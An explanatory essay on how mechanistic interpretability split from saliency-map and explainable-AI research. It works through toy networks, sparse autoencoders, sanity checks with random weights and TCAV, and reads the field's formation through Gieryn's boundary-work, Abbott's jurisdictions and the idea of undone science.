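# How interpretability became a safety research program and what that framing excluded

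## Interpretability and the sociology of how fields form

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because engineers build neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image generators, by choosing a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people decide how such a model learns but not what it learns.

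Several groups of researchers study interpretability. Those in explainable AI look for reasons to give to the people who use a model, regulate it or live with its decisions. Others, in natural language processing, analyze language models. From 2020, another group promoted what it called mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network through its internal computations. This group distinguished its work from earlier kinds and justified it by the need to make advanced AI safe. One explanation for this is social: it happened because of who funded the work, who hired researchers and who decided what counted as a result. The rival explanation is that the boundaries followed real technical differences and the priorities followed results. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of how the methods work and how sociologists study the formation of fields.

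### A network with two neurons

A toy network files messages into three folders: Sport, Accounts and Weather. Each message contains one or more of the words "goal", "invoice" and "rain". Two neurons, units that each hold one number, sit between the words and the folders. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The final number is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every message, while the activations change from one message to the next.

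Suppose training has produced these weights, with each input equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not:

- Neuron 1 = goal + 0.6 × rain
- Neuron 2 = invoice + 0.8 × rain
- Sport = Neuron 1 − 0.75 × Neuron 2
- Accounts = Neuron 2 − (4/3) × Neuron 1
- Weather = 2.5 × Neuron 1 + 2.5 × Neuron 2 − 2.5

Negative folder scores also become zero, and the message goes to the folder with the highest score.

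| Words in the message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sport | Accounts | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| invoice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rain | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| goal and invoice | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 |

We can't understand this network one neuron at a time, because neuron 1 is active for both "goal" and "rain", and no sensible name covers both. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. It is polysemantic here because the network has to distinguish three words with only two neurons, which it does by giving each word its own combination of activations. On a graph of the two activations, "goal" lies along one axis, "invoice" along the other, and "rain" in between. A feature is a property represented inside a network, and researchers usually take it to be a direction of this kind rather than a single neuron. When a network represents more features than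 it has neurons, they call this superposition.

In the last row of the table, a message with both "goal" and "invoice" goes to Weather, the folder for a word it does not contain. The arrangement therefore works only if the words rarely appear together. The idea that a network can spread one concept over several units is old. Barez and colleagues trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. But researchers who inspected text-processing networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 also found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

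A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out a task. The circuit for filing "rain" consists of the weights 0.6 and 0.8 into the two neurons, the two weights of 2.5 out of them, and the 2.5 that Weather subtracts. "Rain" contributes 1.5 to Weather through Neuron 1 and 2.0 through Neuron 2, and neither amount alone exceeds the 2.5 subtracted. A researcher can therefore predict that if Neuron 1 is held at zero and "rain" is sent again, Weather will drop to zero, Accounts will rise to 0.8, and the message will be filed with the invoices. Running the test confirms this. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and they often test faithfulness with interventions like this one.

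A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. Suppose the researcher labels "goal" and "rain" as outdoor words and "invoice" as an indoor one, then trains a probe on the two activations. The probe will be right every time on one-word messages, since Neuron 1 is above 0.5 for the outdoor words and at zero for the indoor one. But the network doesn't use this information to process messages as indoor or outdoor. Probing was at its height between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested layer after layer for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. Barez and colleagues still urge caution about what the presence of information proves.

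### What a sparse autoencoder takes in and puts out

In the toy network, the three words were visible from the start. A large language model has thousands of neurons in a layer and comes with no list of features. To look for the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations.

It takes in the activations of one layer for one input, here two numbers. Its first half, the encoder, turns these into a longer list of numbers, here three, one for the strength of each candidate feature. None of them can be negative. Its second half, the decoder, holds a direction for each candidate feature. It multiplies each direction by the matching strength, adds up the results and so puts out a copy of the original activations. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small, on average over many inputs:

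‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

Here h stands for the original activations, ĥ for the copy and the f's for the strengths. The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which the researcher weights by choosing λ. Researchers commonly fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by stretching the directions.

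The decoder can rebuild the activations for "rain", 0.6 and 0.8, exactly from the "goal" direction at strength 0.6 and the "invoice" direction at 0.8, for a total strength of 1.4. If it also has a direction that points straight at (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild them from that alone, at a strength of 1. Both copies are exact, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training tends to produce a separate direction for "rain" even without a label for the word. Someone still has to look at the messages for which that direction is strong and name it "rain".

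The penalty also distorts the descriptions. With λ at 0.2, the best strength for "rain" is 0.9 instead of 1, because the lower strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the copying error. The distortion is worse for the message with both "goal" and "invoice". Its activations are 1 and 1, and the true description, one unit of each word, has a total strength of 2. But 1.25 units of "rain" plus 0.25 of "goal" give the same activations with a total of 1.5, so the penalty favors a description made up mostly of a word that is not in the message. Though wrong about the message, that description is roughly right about the network, which does classify the message as Weather.

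The method grew out of sparse coding and dictionary learning, which were decades old when interpretability researchers took them up. By mid-2024, researchers were applying the method to models with billions of parameters. Barez and colleagues list its known failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training.

These tools came from studies of the insides of networks, which began separately in language processing and computer vision. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the two areas asked related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but people often treated their work as unconnected. Sociologists have studied, in much older sciences, why the boundaries between fields fall where they do.

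### Boundary-work

Philosophers long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that scientific theories are those that evidence could refute. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead studied how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science in speeches, reports and disputes over jobs. Gieryn defined boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science, such as its methods or values, to build a social boundary that marks other activities as outside it. *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn, 1998) examined disputes over cold fusion and organic farming and found no stable criteria that separate science from non-science absolutely.

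Scientists use boundary-work for expansion when they want authority over areas that others control. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and a place in education for science, and his rivals were the churches and the engineers. He described science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth having even without practical results when he contrasted it with engineering.

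Another use is protecting autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic science, contributed very little to the leak, and should stay free of controls. When the same panel hinted that the government should spend more on basic science, it credited that science with America's technological lead.

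The remaining use is expulsion, which Gieryn called monopolization. One group keeps authority and resources for itself by defining a rival as an outsider. His example is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull show which organs are large. The public regarded their leading advocate, George Combe, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The anatomists of the city's medical school and their allies argued that religious and political ambitions had spoiled the phrenologists' judgment, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to the public because no expert would support them. Combe replied that the experts had made up their minds beforehand, and told audiences to observe nature for themselves.

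The dispute over phrenology involved evidence as well as rhetoric. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, and Combe responded by calling phrenology an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Combe lost the dispute. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not get a phrenological section. Combe was never accepted into respectable physiological psychology, though some phrenological ideas later were.

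The Edinburgh case also shows the limits of this kind of analysis. The anatomists stood to lose reputation and teaching territory if Combe won, but it is also true that character cannot be read from skulls. A boundary can serve someone's interests and still mark a real difference, so a sociologist who has documented the interests still needs technical evidence to judge whether the difference was real. Gieryn accused none of these scientists of bad faith, since science is in fact both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical. Treating their descriptions as inventions, Gieryn wrote, assumes that the public is gullible and scientists are cynical. But scientists also compete for power and money like other people, so their interests cannot be ignored.

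Any two research groups differ in dozens of real ways, but only a few of those differences become boundaries. Interests can help explain which ones do. Gieryn expected scientists to draw boundaries in the same style among themselves, between disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations. Interpretability is a case of this milder kind, which doesn't require calling anyone a pseudoscientist.

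### Jurisdiction

Boundary-work concerns how people describe a field, while the sociologist Andrew Abbott started from the work people do in it. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as a system in which each competes with its neighbors for jurisdictions, which are recognized claims to particular kinds of problem. In Abbott's account, professional work runs in a cycle. In diagnosis, the professional classifies a client's trouble as a case of something the profession knows about, and in treatment, the professional offers a remedy. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right remedy is not obvious.

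The person whose message about a goal and an invoice went to Weather could take the complaint to several kinds of specialist. An explainable-AI researcher might say the problem is that the network gave no reason for its choice, and would show which words counted. A mechanistic researcher would find two features interfering in a shared pair of neurons, and would change the weights. A tester who never looks inside the network would notice that the training messages rarely combined the two words, and would add some that did. All three diagnoses are correct, but the one the network's owner accepts determines who gets the work, so professions compete over how to describe a problem before they compete over how to solve it.

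Professions press their claims in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Abbott (1986), in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, followed one such struggle by counting lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The American lawyers competed mainly with corporations, and the English lawyers mainly with the state. Transferring land was the largest part of an English solicitor's business, and in 1897 one opponent of official land registration called any move towards it "a public calamity".

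Abbott noted that counting complaints misses cases where a profession loses territory without a quarrel because its clients go elsewhere. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, remarked that the merchants of the City of London had largely stopped taking their disputes to the High Court and were using arbitrators of their own choosing. Abbott found little sign that the lawyers had fought this. A research method could lose ground in the same way if students, funders and employers turned to another, so the lack of an open dispute in interpretability would be weak evidence that nobody lost ground.

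### Epistemic cultures and undone science

Groups may also differ in what they accept as knowledge. Karin Knorr Cetina studied a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory from the inside and coined the term "epistemic cultures". *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*, by Kruse and Silvast, quotes Knorr Cetina's definition of these as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge". Knorr Cetina was interested in the instruments, methods and procedures that produce findings, and different ones produce different findings. Of two groups studying the toy network, one might accept a result when a probe accurately reads a property from messages it has not seen before, while the other might accept a result only after someone has switched off a neuron and watched a message change folders. The two groups could misunderstand each other even if both were careful and honest.

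Undone science is research that some group wants but no one funds or carries out. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea, which coauthor David Hess had developed earlier, with a dispute over chlorine. Regulators in the United States and Canada judged chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricted those shown to be harmful. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the two countries, wanted to treat the thousands of chlorinated chemicals as a single class and have industry develop alternatives. Industry had spent decades developing chlorine chemistry, and much of the research on doing without chlorine had not been done. One informant at the commission, who opposed its proposal, agreed that the world could live without chlorine but said that history had gone the other way.

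The concept applies only when some group wants the research. Otherwise it would cover every topic that nobody has studied, though Frickel and colleagues allow that a gap can go unmentioned until someone challenges the mainstream. Their main claim is that research tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups because elites set funders' agendas. But they call this "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree, and some projects need no outside money. Leaving a question unstudied can also be right, if the work would have been futile or something else mattered more.

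### How to tell whether money shaped a field

Historians have shown that military and industrial funders shaped entire disciplines by supporting some subfields and neglecting others. A researcher trying to show this influence in a particular field can draw on participants' accounts, documents, and comparisons between groups with different funders.

Participants know things that no document records, such as why they dropped a project. For the chlorine study, Jeff Howard, one of Frickel's co-authors, conducted twenty-seven interviews with regulators, campaigners and chemists, and checked them against press releases, trade magazines and testimony to Congress. But people may remember their own part too favorably, and those who lost an argument may blame money for it, so an admission that embarrasses the speaker is better evidence than a complaint about a rival. Interviews can also reveal influence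 that has nothing to do with money. Another co-author, Joanna Kempner, found scientists who avoided certain topics under pressure from outside groups, so a field's agenda could change even when its funding hardly changed.

Documents are useful evidence partly because they are dated. A call for proposals that lists the problems a funder will support is good evidence of what the funder wanted at that time, but poor evidence that anyone changed course, because researchers are skilled at describing their existing work in the words of the latest call. The case that the call changed research is stronger if a topic was rare before it and common afterward, and stronger still if researchers who did not apply carried on as before.

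Another approach is to compare researchers across employers. If company and university researchers with the same training choose different questions, the employer is one possible cause. Frickel and colleagues ask for more systematic comparisons of this kind, across academic, government, industry and community settings. But people choose their employers, and someone who already cares about a problem will go where others work on it. Companies may also have models and computers that universities lack, so employers may differ in what researchers can do as well as in what they are paid to do. The most telling comparison follows the same people through a change of employer, or one group through a change in what its funder wants.

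Dates matter for the rival explanation too. If a method produced its results before the grants came, the funders were following the science. If the grants came first, influence is more plausible, but a funder may also have backed the method early for good reasons, and we cannot tell from the order of events whether a funder did that or distorted the field.

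## The break with saliency maps and explainable AI

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that before 2020, machine learning mostly meant classifying images, and interpreting an image classifier mostly meant making a saliency map. A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affected the output. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", wanted to separate his own work from saliency maps. Whether the two differed technically depends on the maps' flaws and on what Olah's group offered instead.

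### Explainable AI before 2020

By then, researchers in explainable AI had built tools to answer many questions. LIME (2016) explains a single decision of any classifier by fitting a simple linear model that imitates the classifier on similar inputs. The linear model's weights show which parts of the input mattered. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise, for example to approve a loan application it rejected. Other tools find the past cases that a model treats as most similar to the present one, or train a second model to write an explanation in words.

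These researchers had not agreed on what they were trying to achieve. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called models interpretable without defining the word. Some authors wanted reasons to trust a model, while others wanted to find causes in data, help people make decisions, or check for discrimination. European lawmakers were also proposing a right to an explanation. Lipton thought that people ask for interpretations when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. For example, one model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, the same patients would have received less of it.

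Lipton divided interpretability methods into two kinds, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, because a person can follow the whole calculation, because each part has a meaning, or because the training procedure comes with guarantees. A post-hoc explanation extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations, and so are the reasons people give for their own decisions, since people don't examine their neurons to find them. Lipton warned that a post-hoc explanation designed to satisfy people could be plausible but wrong, as when a university credits an applicant's "leadership" to hide racial discrimination. He asked researchers to state which meaning of interpretability they intended and to show evidence for it. One meaning he listed was "a low-level mechanistic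 understanding of our models", and Olah's group built a research program on that idea four years later.

### A saliency map with two pixels

Suppose a model looks at an image of two pixels and scores how much it resembles a bird:

Bird score = 3 × left − 1 × right

In one image, the left pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and the right pixel 0.1, so the score is 2.6. A gradient map shows how fast the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. Raising the left pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, a rate of 3. Raising the right pixel by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.01, a rate of −1. These two rates make up the gradient, and the map colors each pixel by its rate.

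The rates in this model are its weights, and they are the same for every image. In a deep network, neurons switch on and off as the image changes, so the rates calculated for one image hold only for images close to it. Lipton cautioned that after moving a single pixel, "you may get a very different saliency map".

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, and researchers devised many variants. One multiplies each rate by the pixel's brightness, which here gives 2.7 and −0.1. Integrated gradients averages the rates over a series of images from a blank one to the real one before multiplying, and gives the same answer for a linear model like this. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backward through the network but discards negative values along the way. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, a late stage of the network, so it marks broad regions instead of pixels. Guided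 GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

### The sanity checks

Researchers often chose among saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the pictures depended on the model at all. The paper was written mostly by researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories.

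In one test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back toward the image, and redrew the map at every step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. Another test shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorizing, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The paper argues that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

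They ran the tests on a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and in the weight test their maps showed no change however much of the network was random. The methods that multiply by the input had mixed results, for a reason that the two-pixel model makes visible. Suppose its random weights are −1 and 2:

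| | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient × brightness, trained weights | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Gradient × brightness, random weights | −0.9 | 0.2 |

With random weights, the gradient is largest at the right pixel instead of the left. After multiplication by the input, the left pixel still dominates because it is bright, and only the signs have changed. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect in a photograph of a bird. They could still make out the bird after randomizing several blocks of the network, although the signed correlation between the old and new maps had dropped to zero almost immediately.

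They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. Their analysis of a very small network suggests why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby neurons are active, and that pattern stays the same throughout a uniform patch of the image but changes along an edge. Because an edge map of a bird looks like a bird, a person who expects the map to show why the model answered "bird" can mistake the outline for the reason.

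This was damaging evidence against some saliency methods but not all, since the original gradient map had passed. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as a step toward better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome also depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers in explainable AI meanwhile adopted the tests. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes them alongside other measures of quality, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to the maps of a new image classifier.

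### Where the new name came from

Olah was at Google Brain while many of his colleagues were turning against saliency maps. In social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he recalled a walk with a senior colleague who told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would persuade such people that he was doing something else and deserved "a second look". When he started an interpretability team at OpenAI, he also gave the term a technical meaning based on the team's goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. These memories are several years old, but they are fairly good evidence, because a scientist has little reason to invent an admission that he chose a term partly for its effect on skeptics.

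Olah had been gentler about saliency in print. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), he, Satyanarayan and colleagues were still trying to repair saliency methods. They objected that a single pixel means little and that the usual map covers one class at a time, so they applied the same kind of calculation inside the network. This let them measure, for example, how much a detector for floppy ears contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever". They acknowledged that recent work had found many such techniques unreliable, but considered the calculation sound between neighboring layers, where the relationship is close to linear.

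The break came in March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The word "mechanistic" appears only in the author contributions note, which credits Olah with early attempts to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Several of the researchers later moved to Anthropic, where they used the term often. In 2021 they defined it as reverse-engineering a network's computations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

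### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues modeled their essay on the beginnings of cell theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, two of which survive while the third was badly wrong. The essay has three claims of its own, which the group called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and researchers can understand them.
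- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The group called this universality.

Their main example for the first claim was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, each at its own angle. They gave seven arguments that the neurons did detect curves. When they adjusted an image step by step to make one of the neurons fire more strongly, the image filled with curves. The photographs and artificial drawings that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

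The other three arguments came from the weights. A curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Its weights are positive wherever a simpler detector matches the direction of the curve at that point, and negative for detectors at opposing angles, so a reader can follow how the network assembles a curve. Neurons in later layers use the result to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers used their explanation to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

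A longer circuit detects dog heads. It spans several layers and has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to either. A cruder detector for any jumble of fur, eyes and snout could have worked, and the researchers were surprised that training had produced the more structured arrangement.

An analysis like this consists of reading the weights, so it can't fail the way guided backpropagation did. Replacing the weights with random numbers would leave nothing to read. Someone might still see a pattern in the noise, but a handmade version based on that pattern would be unlikely to work. The group had much less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four kinds of image network, and they called this evidence anecdotal.

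### "Zoom In" as boundary-work

Olah and colleagues engaged in what Gieryn would call boundary-work, attributing the characteristics of a natural science to their own research. They likened it to the microscope, cell biology and neuroscience, and wrote of spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. They called claims about circuits falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They described most other interpretability research as aiming to give "simple explanations of an entire neural network's behavior", and much of it as focused more on whether a method is useful than on whether its findings are true.

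This is an odd description of saliency maps, which explain one output at a time. The essay never discusses them, although Olah later named them as the reason for the new term. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) defended the same boundary in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, but with almost the opposite description. They held that explainable AI deals with narrow aspects of a system and mechanistic interpretability with the whole. The two accounts are compatible, because Olah's group hoped that understanding many small circuits would add up to understanding the model. But the work looked small and rigorous compared with one field and comprehensive compared with another, just as Tyndall's science looked practical compared with religion and theoretical compared with engineering.

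Olah and colleagues weren't trying to exclude earlier interpretability researchers. They credited them with the same scientific approach and acknowledged that others had already made versions of the first and third claims. They counted themselves in a community that worried about not being taken seriously, and they answered that worry by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They had to win over machine-learning researchers who had dismissed interpretability, so the boundary protected the new work's reputation more than it harmed explainable AI.

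### Explaining an output and explaining a network

Kästner and Crook describe explainable AI as a strategy of divide and conquer, in which researchers develop many methods and match each to a user and a situation. They accept that it works for many purposes, and that LIME helps people choose the better of two classifiers. But they object that the separate answers, even taken together, don't explain how the system works, so no one can use them to predict what it will do in a new situation.

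For example, the toy network that files messages mistakenly put one containing "goal" and "invoice" under Weather. Multiplying gradient by input gives each of those words a score of 2.5 for Weather, and gives zero to "rain", which the message doesn't contain. These scores correctly identify which words counted, but they don't show that the mistake happened because "rain" shares two neurons with the other words.

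Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, an image model that could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

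Kästner and Crook think mechanistic interpretability differs from explainable AI in how it coordinates methods, not in the methods themselves. Like biologists, mechanistic researchers break a behavior into smaller functions, find the parts that carry them out, and rebuild the behavior to check their explanation. Kästner and Crook consider the handmade curve detector a severe test, one that a false explanation would probably have failed. They answer the objection that large models have too many parameters to inspect one by one by pointing out that patterns recur. They acknowledge that biologists still don't understand the brain, but reply that researchers have complete access to an artificial network and can run any experiment on it. They argue that researchers can only find out whether networks divide neatly into functional parts by trying. They concede that the work takes a lot of resources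 and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and they want it to complement explainable AI instead of replacing it.

In 2020, Olah's group aimed to understand the functional organization of a whole network, but their case study didn't yet show this. The curve circuit involves some 50,000 parameters in the early layers of one image classifier, and the group admitted that polysemantic neurons greatly limited their reasoning about networks. The circuit work was still a departure, and Saphra and Wiegreffe, who criticize the later division between communities, call it "crucial and novel within computer vision".

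### Old methods and old failures in mechanistic work

If the difference lies in how researchers combine their methods, mechanistic researchers can use gradients too, and they soon did so again. They can test directly which components of a model matter by changing each one's activation and rerunning the model, but this is slow when there are many thousands of components. Attribution patching, which the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. In the toy network, holding Neuron 1 at zero for the message "rain" lowers its activation by 0.6. The gradient of Weather at that neuron is 2.5, so the estimated drop in Weather is 1.5. The real drop is 1, because the score can't go below zero.

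This is again gradient times input, applied to neurons instead of pixels, and Olah and his coauthors had already used much the same formula in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the mechanistic community has abandoned its early goal of distinguishing itself from saliency. But the formula serves a different purpose here, producing a shortlist of components that researchers can check by intervening on the model.

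Critics also argue that mechanistic methods have failed in the same way as saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that predicted social emotions.

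In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the 2018 check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge where in a text the feature was active. In many settings its judgments were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models, and the gap was narrower for larger models.

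In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, either fixing them at random values or keeping them close to random values throughout training. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of making targeted edits to the model, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The researchers also made artificial data from features they had chosen. In the more realistic version, three of the four autoencoder designs they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

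The parallel with 2018 is close but not exact. Guided backpropagation produced the same picture whatever the weights were. Heap and colleagues, by contrast, found that features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens (the words or pieces of words a language model takes as input), while features from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Training had changed the features, but the scores researchers used to judge them often did not reflect the change.

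## The line between discovered features and human-chosen concepts

Been Kim and Justin Gilmer, two of the researchers who tested saliency maps against random weights, also worked on an alternative. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in which the user picks a concept and measures how much it matters to a classifier. For example, a user can test whether a photo classifier recognizes zebras by their stripes, which they would have to guess from a map of pixels. Mechanistic researchers hoped instead to discover the features a model had learned, including any that no one had thought of beforehand.

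### How TCAV works

To test for stripes, the user collects photos of striped things and some random photos, and records the activations each photo produces in one layer of the network. The user then trains a linear classifier, in effect a probe, to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the striped photos' activations.

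Suppose the layer has two neurons, and activations cluster around (5, 4) for striped photos and (1, 1) for random ones. If the clusters are round and equally large, the concept direction runs from the center of the random cluster to the center of the striped one. That is 4 units along the first neuron and 3 along the second, or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to a length of 1.

The next step is to work out how the zebra score would change if a photo's activations moved slightly in that direction. This is the photo's sensitivity to the concept:

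S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) stands for the activations that photo x produces, h for the calculation that turns activations into a zebra score, and v for the concept direction. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each neuron instead of each pixel, and again it differs from photo to photo. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity:

| Zebra photo | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes, (0.8, 0.6) | Sensitivity to a random direction, (0.6, −0.8) |
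|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, −2) | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For the first photo, the sensitivity to stripes is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Four of the five photos have a positive sensitivity, so the score is 0.8. But the random direction, which a user could get by training the classifier on two batches of random photos, also scores 0.8. Another two batches could just as easily give the opposite direction, which reverses every sign and scores 0.2. Random directions therefore average 0.5. To check a concept, Kim and colleagues train its direction many times, typically 500, against new random photos each time. In this example, new random photos might tilt the stripe direction to (0.6, 0.8) or (0.96, 0.28), which score 0.8 and 0.6. They accept the concept only if a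 statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of a real network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

The score ignores the size of each sensitivity. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of attacks on concept-based methods, describes a variant that averages the sensitivities instead, which would give 0.9 for stripes and 0.3 for the random direction.

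Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two widely used photo classifiers. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but "female" also mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks on gender labels. To test TCAV against a known answer, the team wrote captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photos without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for two of the networks judged correctly 52% of the time whether the picture or the caption mattered more, barely better than guessing.

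The team also studied a model that grades diabetic eye disease. TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm mattered when the model gave the mild grade, though doctors associate it with the next grade up. The model did often grade mild cases too high, and the doctor who advised the team wanted to reduce the weight it gave those aneurysms.

### Concepts the model does not use

A TCAV user learns only about the concepts they thought to test, and the result can mislead them. The probe on the toy network distinguished outdoor words from "invoice" by reading Neuron 1 alone. Suppose a TCAV user takes that neuron as the "outdoor" direction. For each unit increase in Neuron 1, the Sport score rises by 1, the Weather score rises by 2.5 and the Accounts score falls by 4/3. "Outdoor" therefore gets a TCAV score of 1 for Sport, 1 for Weather and 0 for Accounts, and the user could wrongly conclude that the network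 sorts messages by where things happen.

When Kim and colleagues used a neural network to rank photos of stripes by their closeness to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. A test of whether a classifier relied on "CEO" might therefore measure whether it relied on suits.

Researchers can make sure that a model uses their chosen concepts by building them in. A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list. A model for eye disease might have to report aneurysms, bleeding and scars before giving a grade, and a doctor could correct one of these and see whether the grade changed. But Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers if the list leaves out something important. Newer versions restore the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, but people can't interpret that information.

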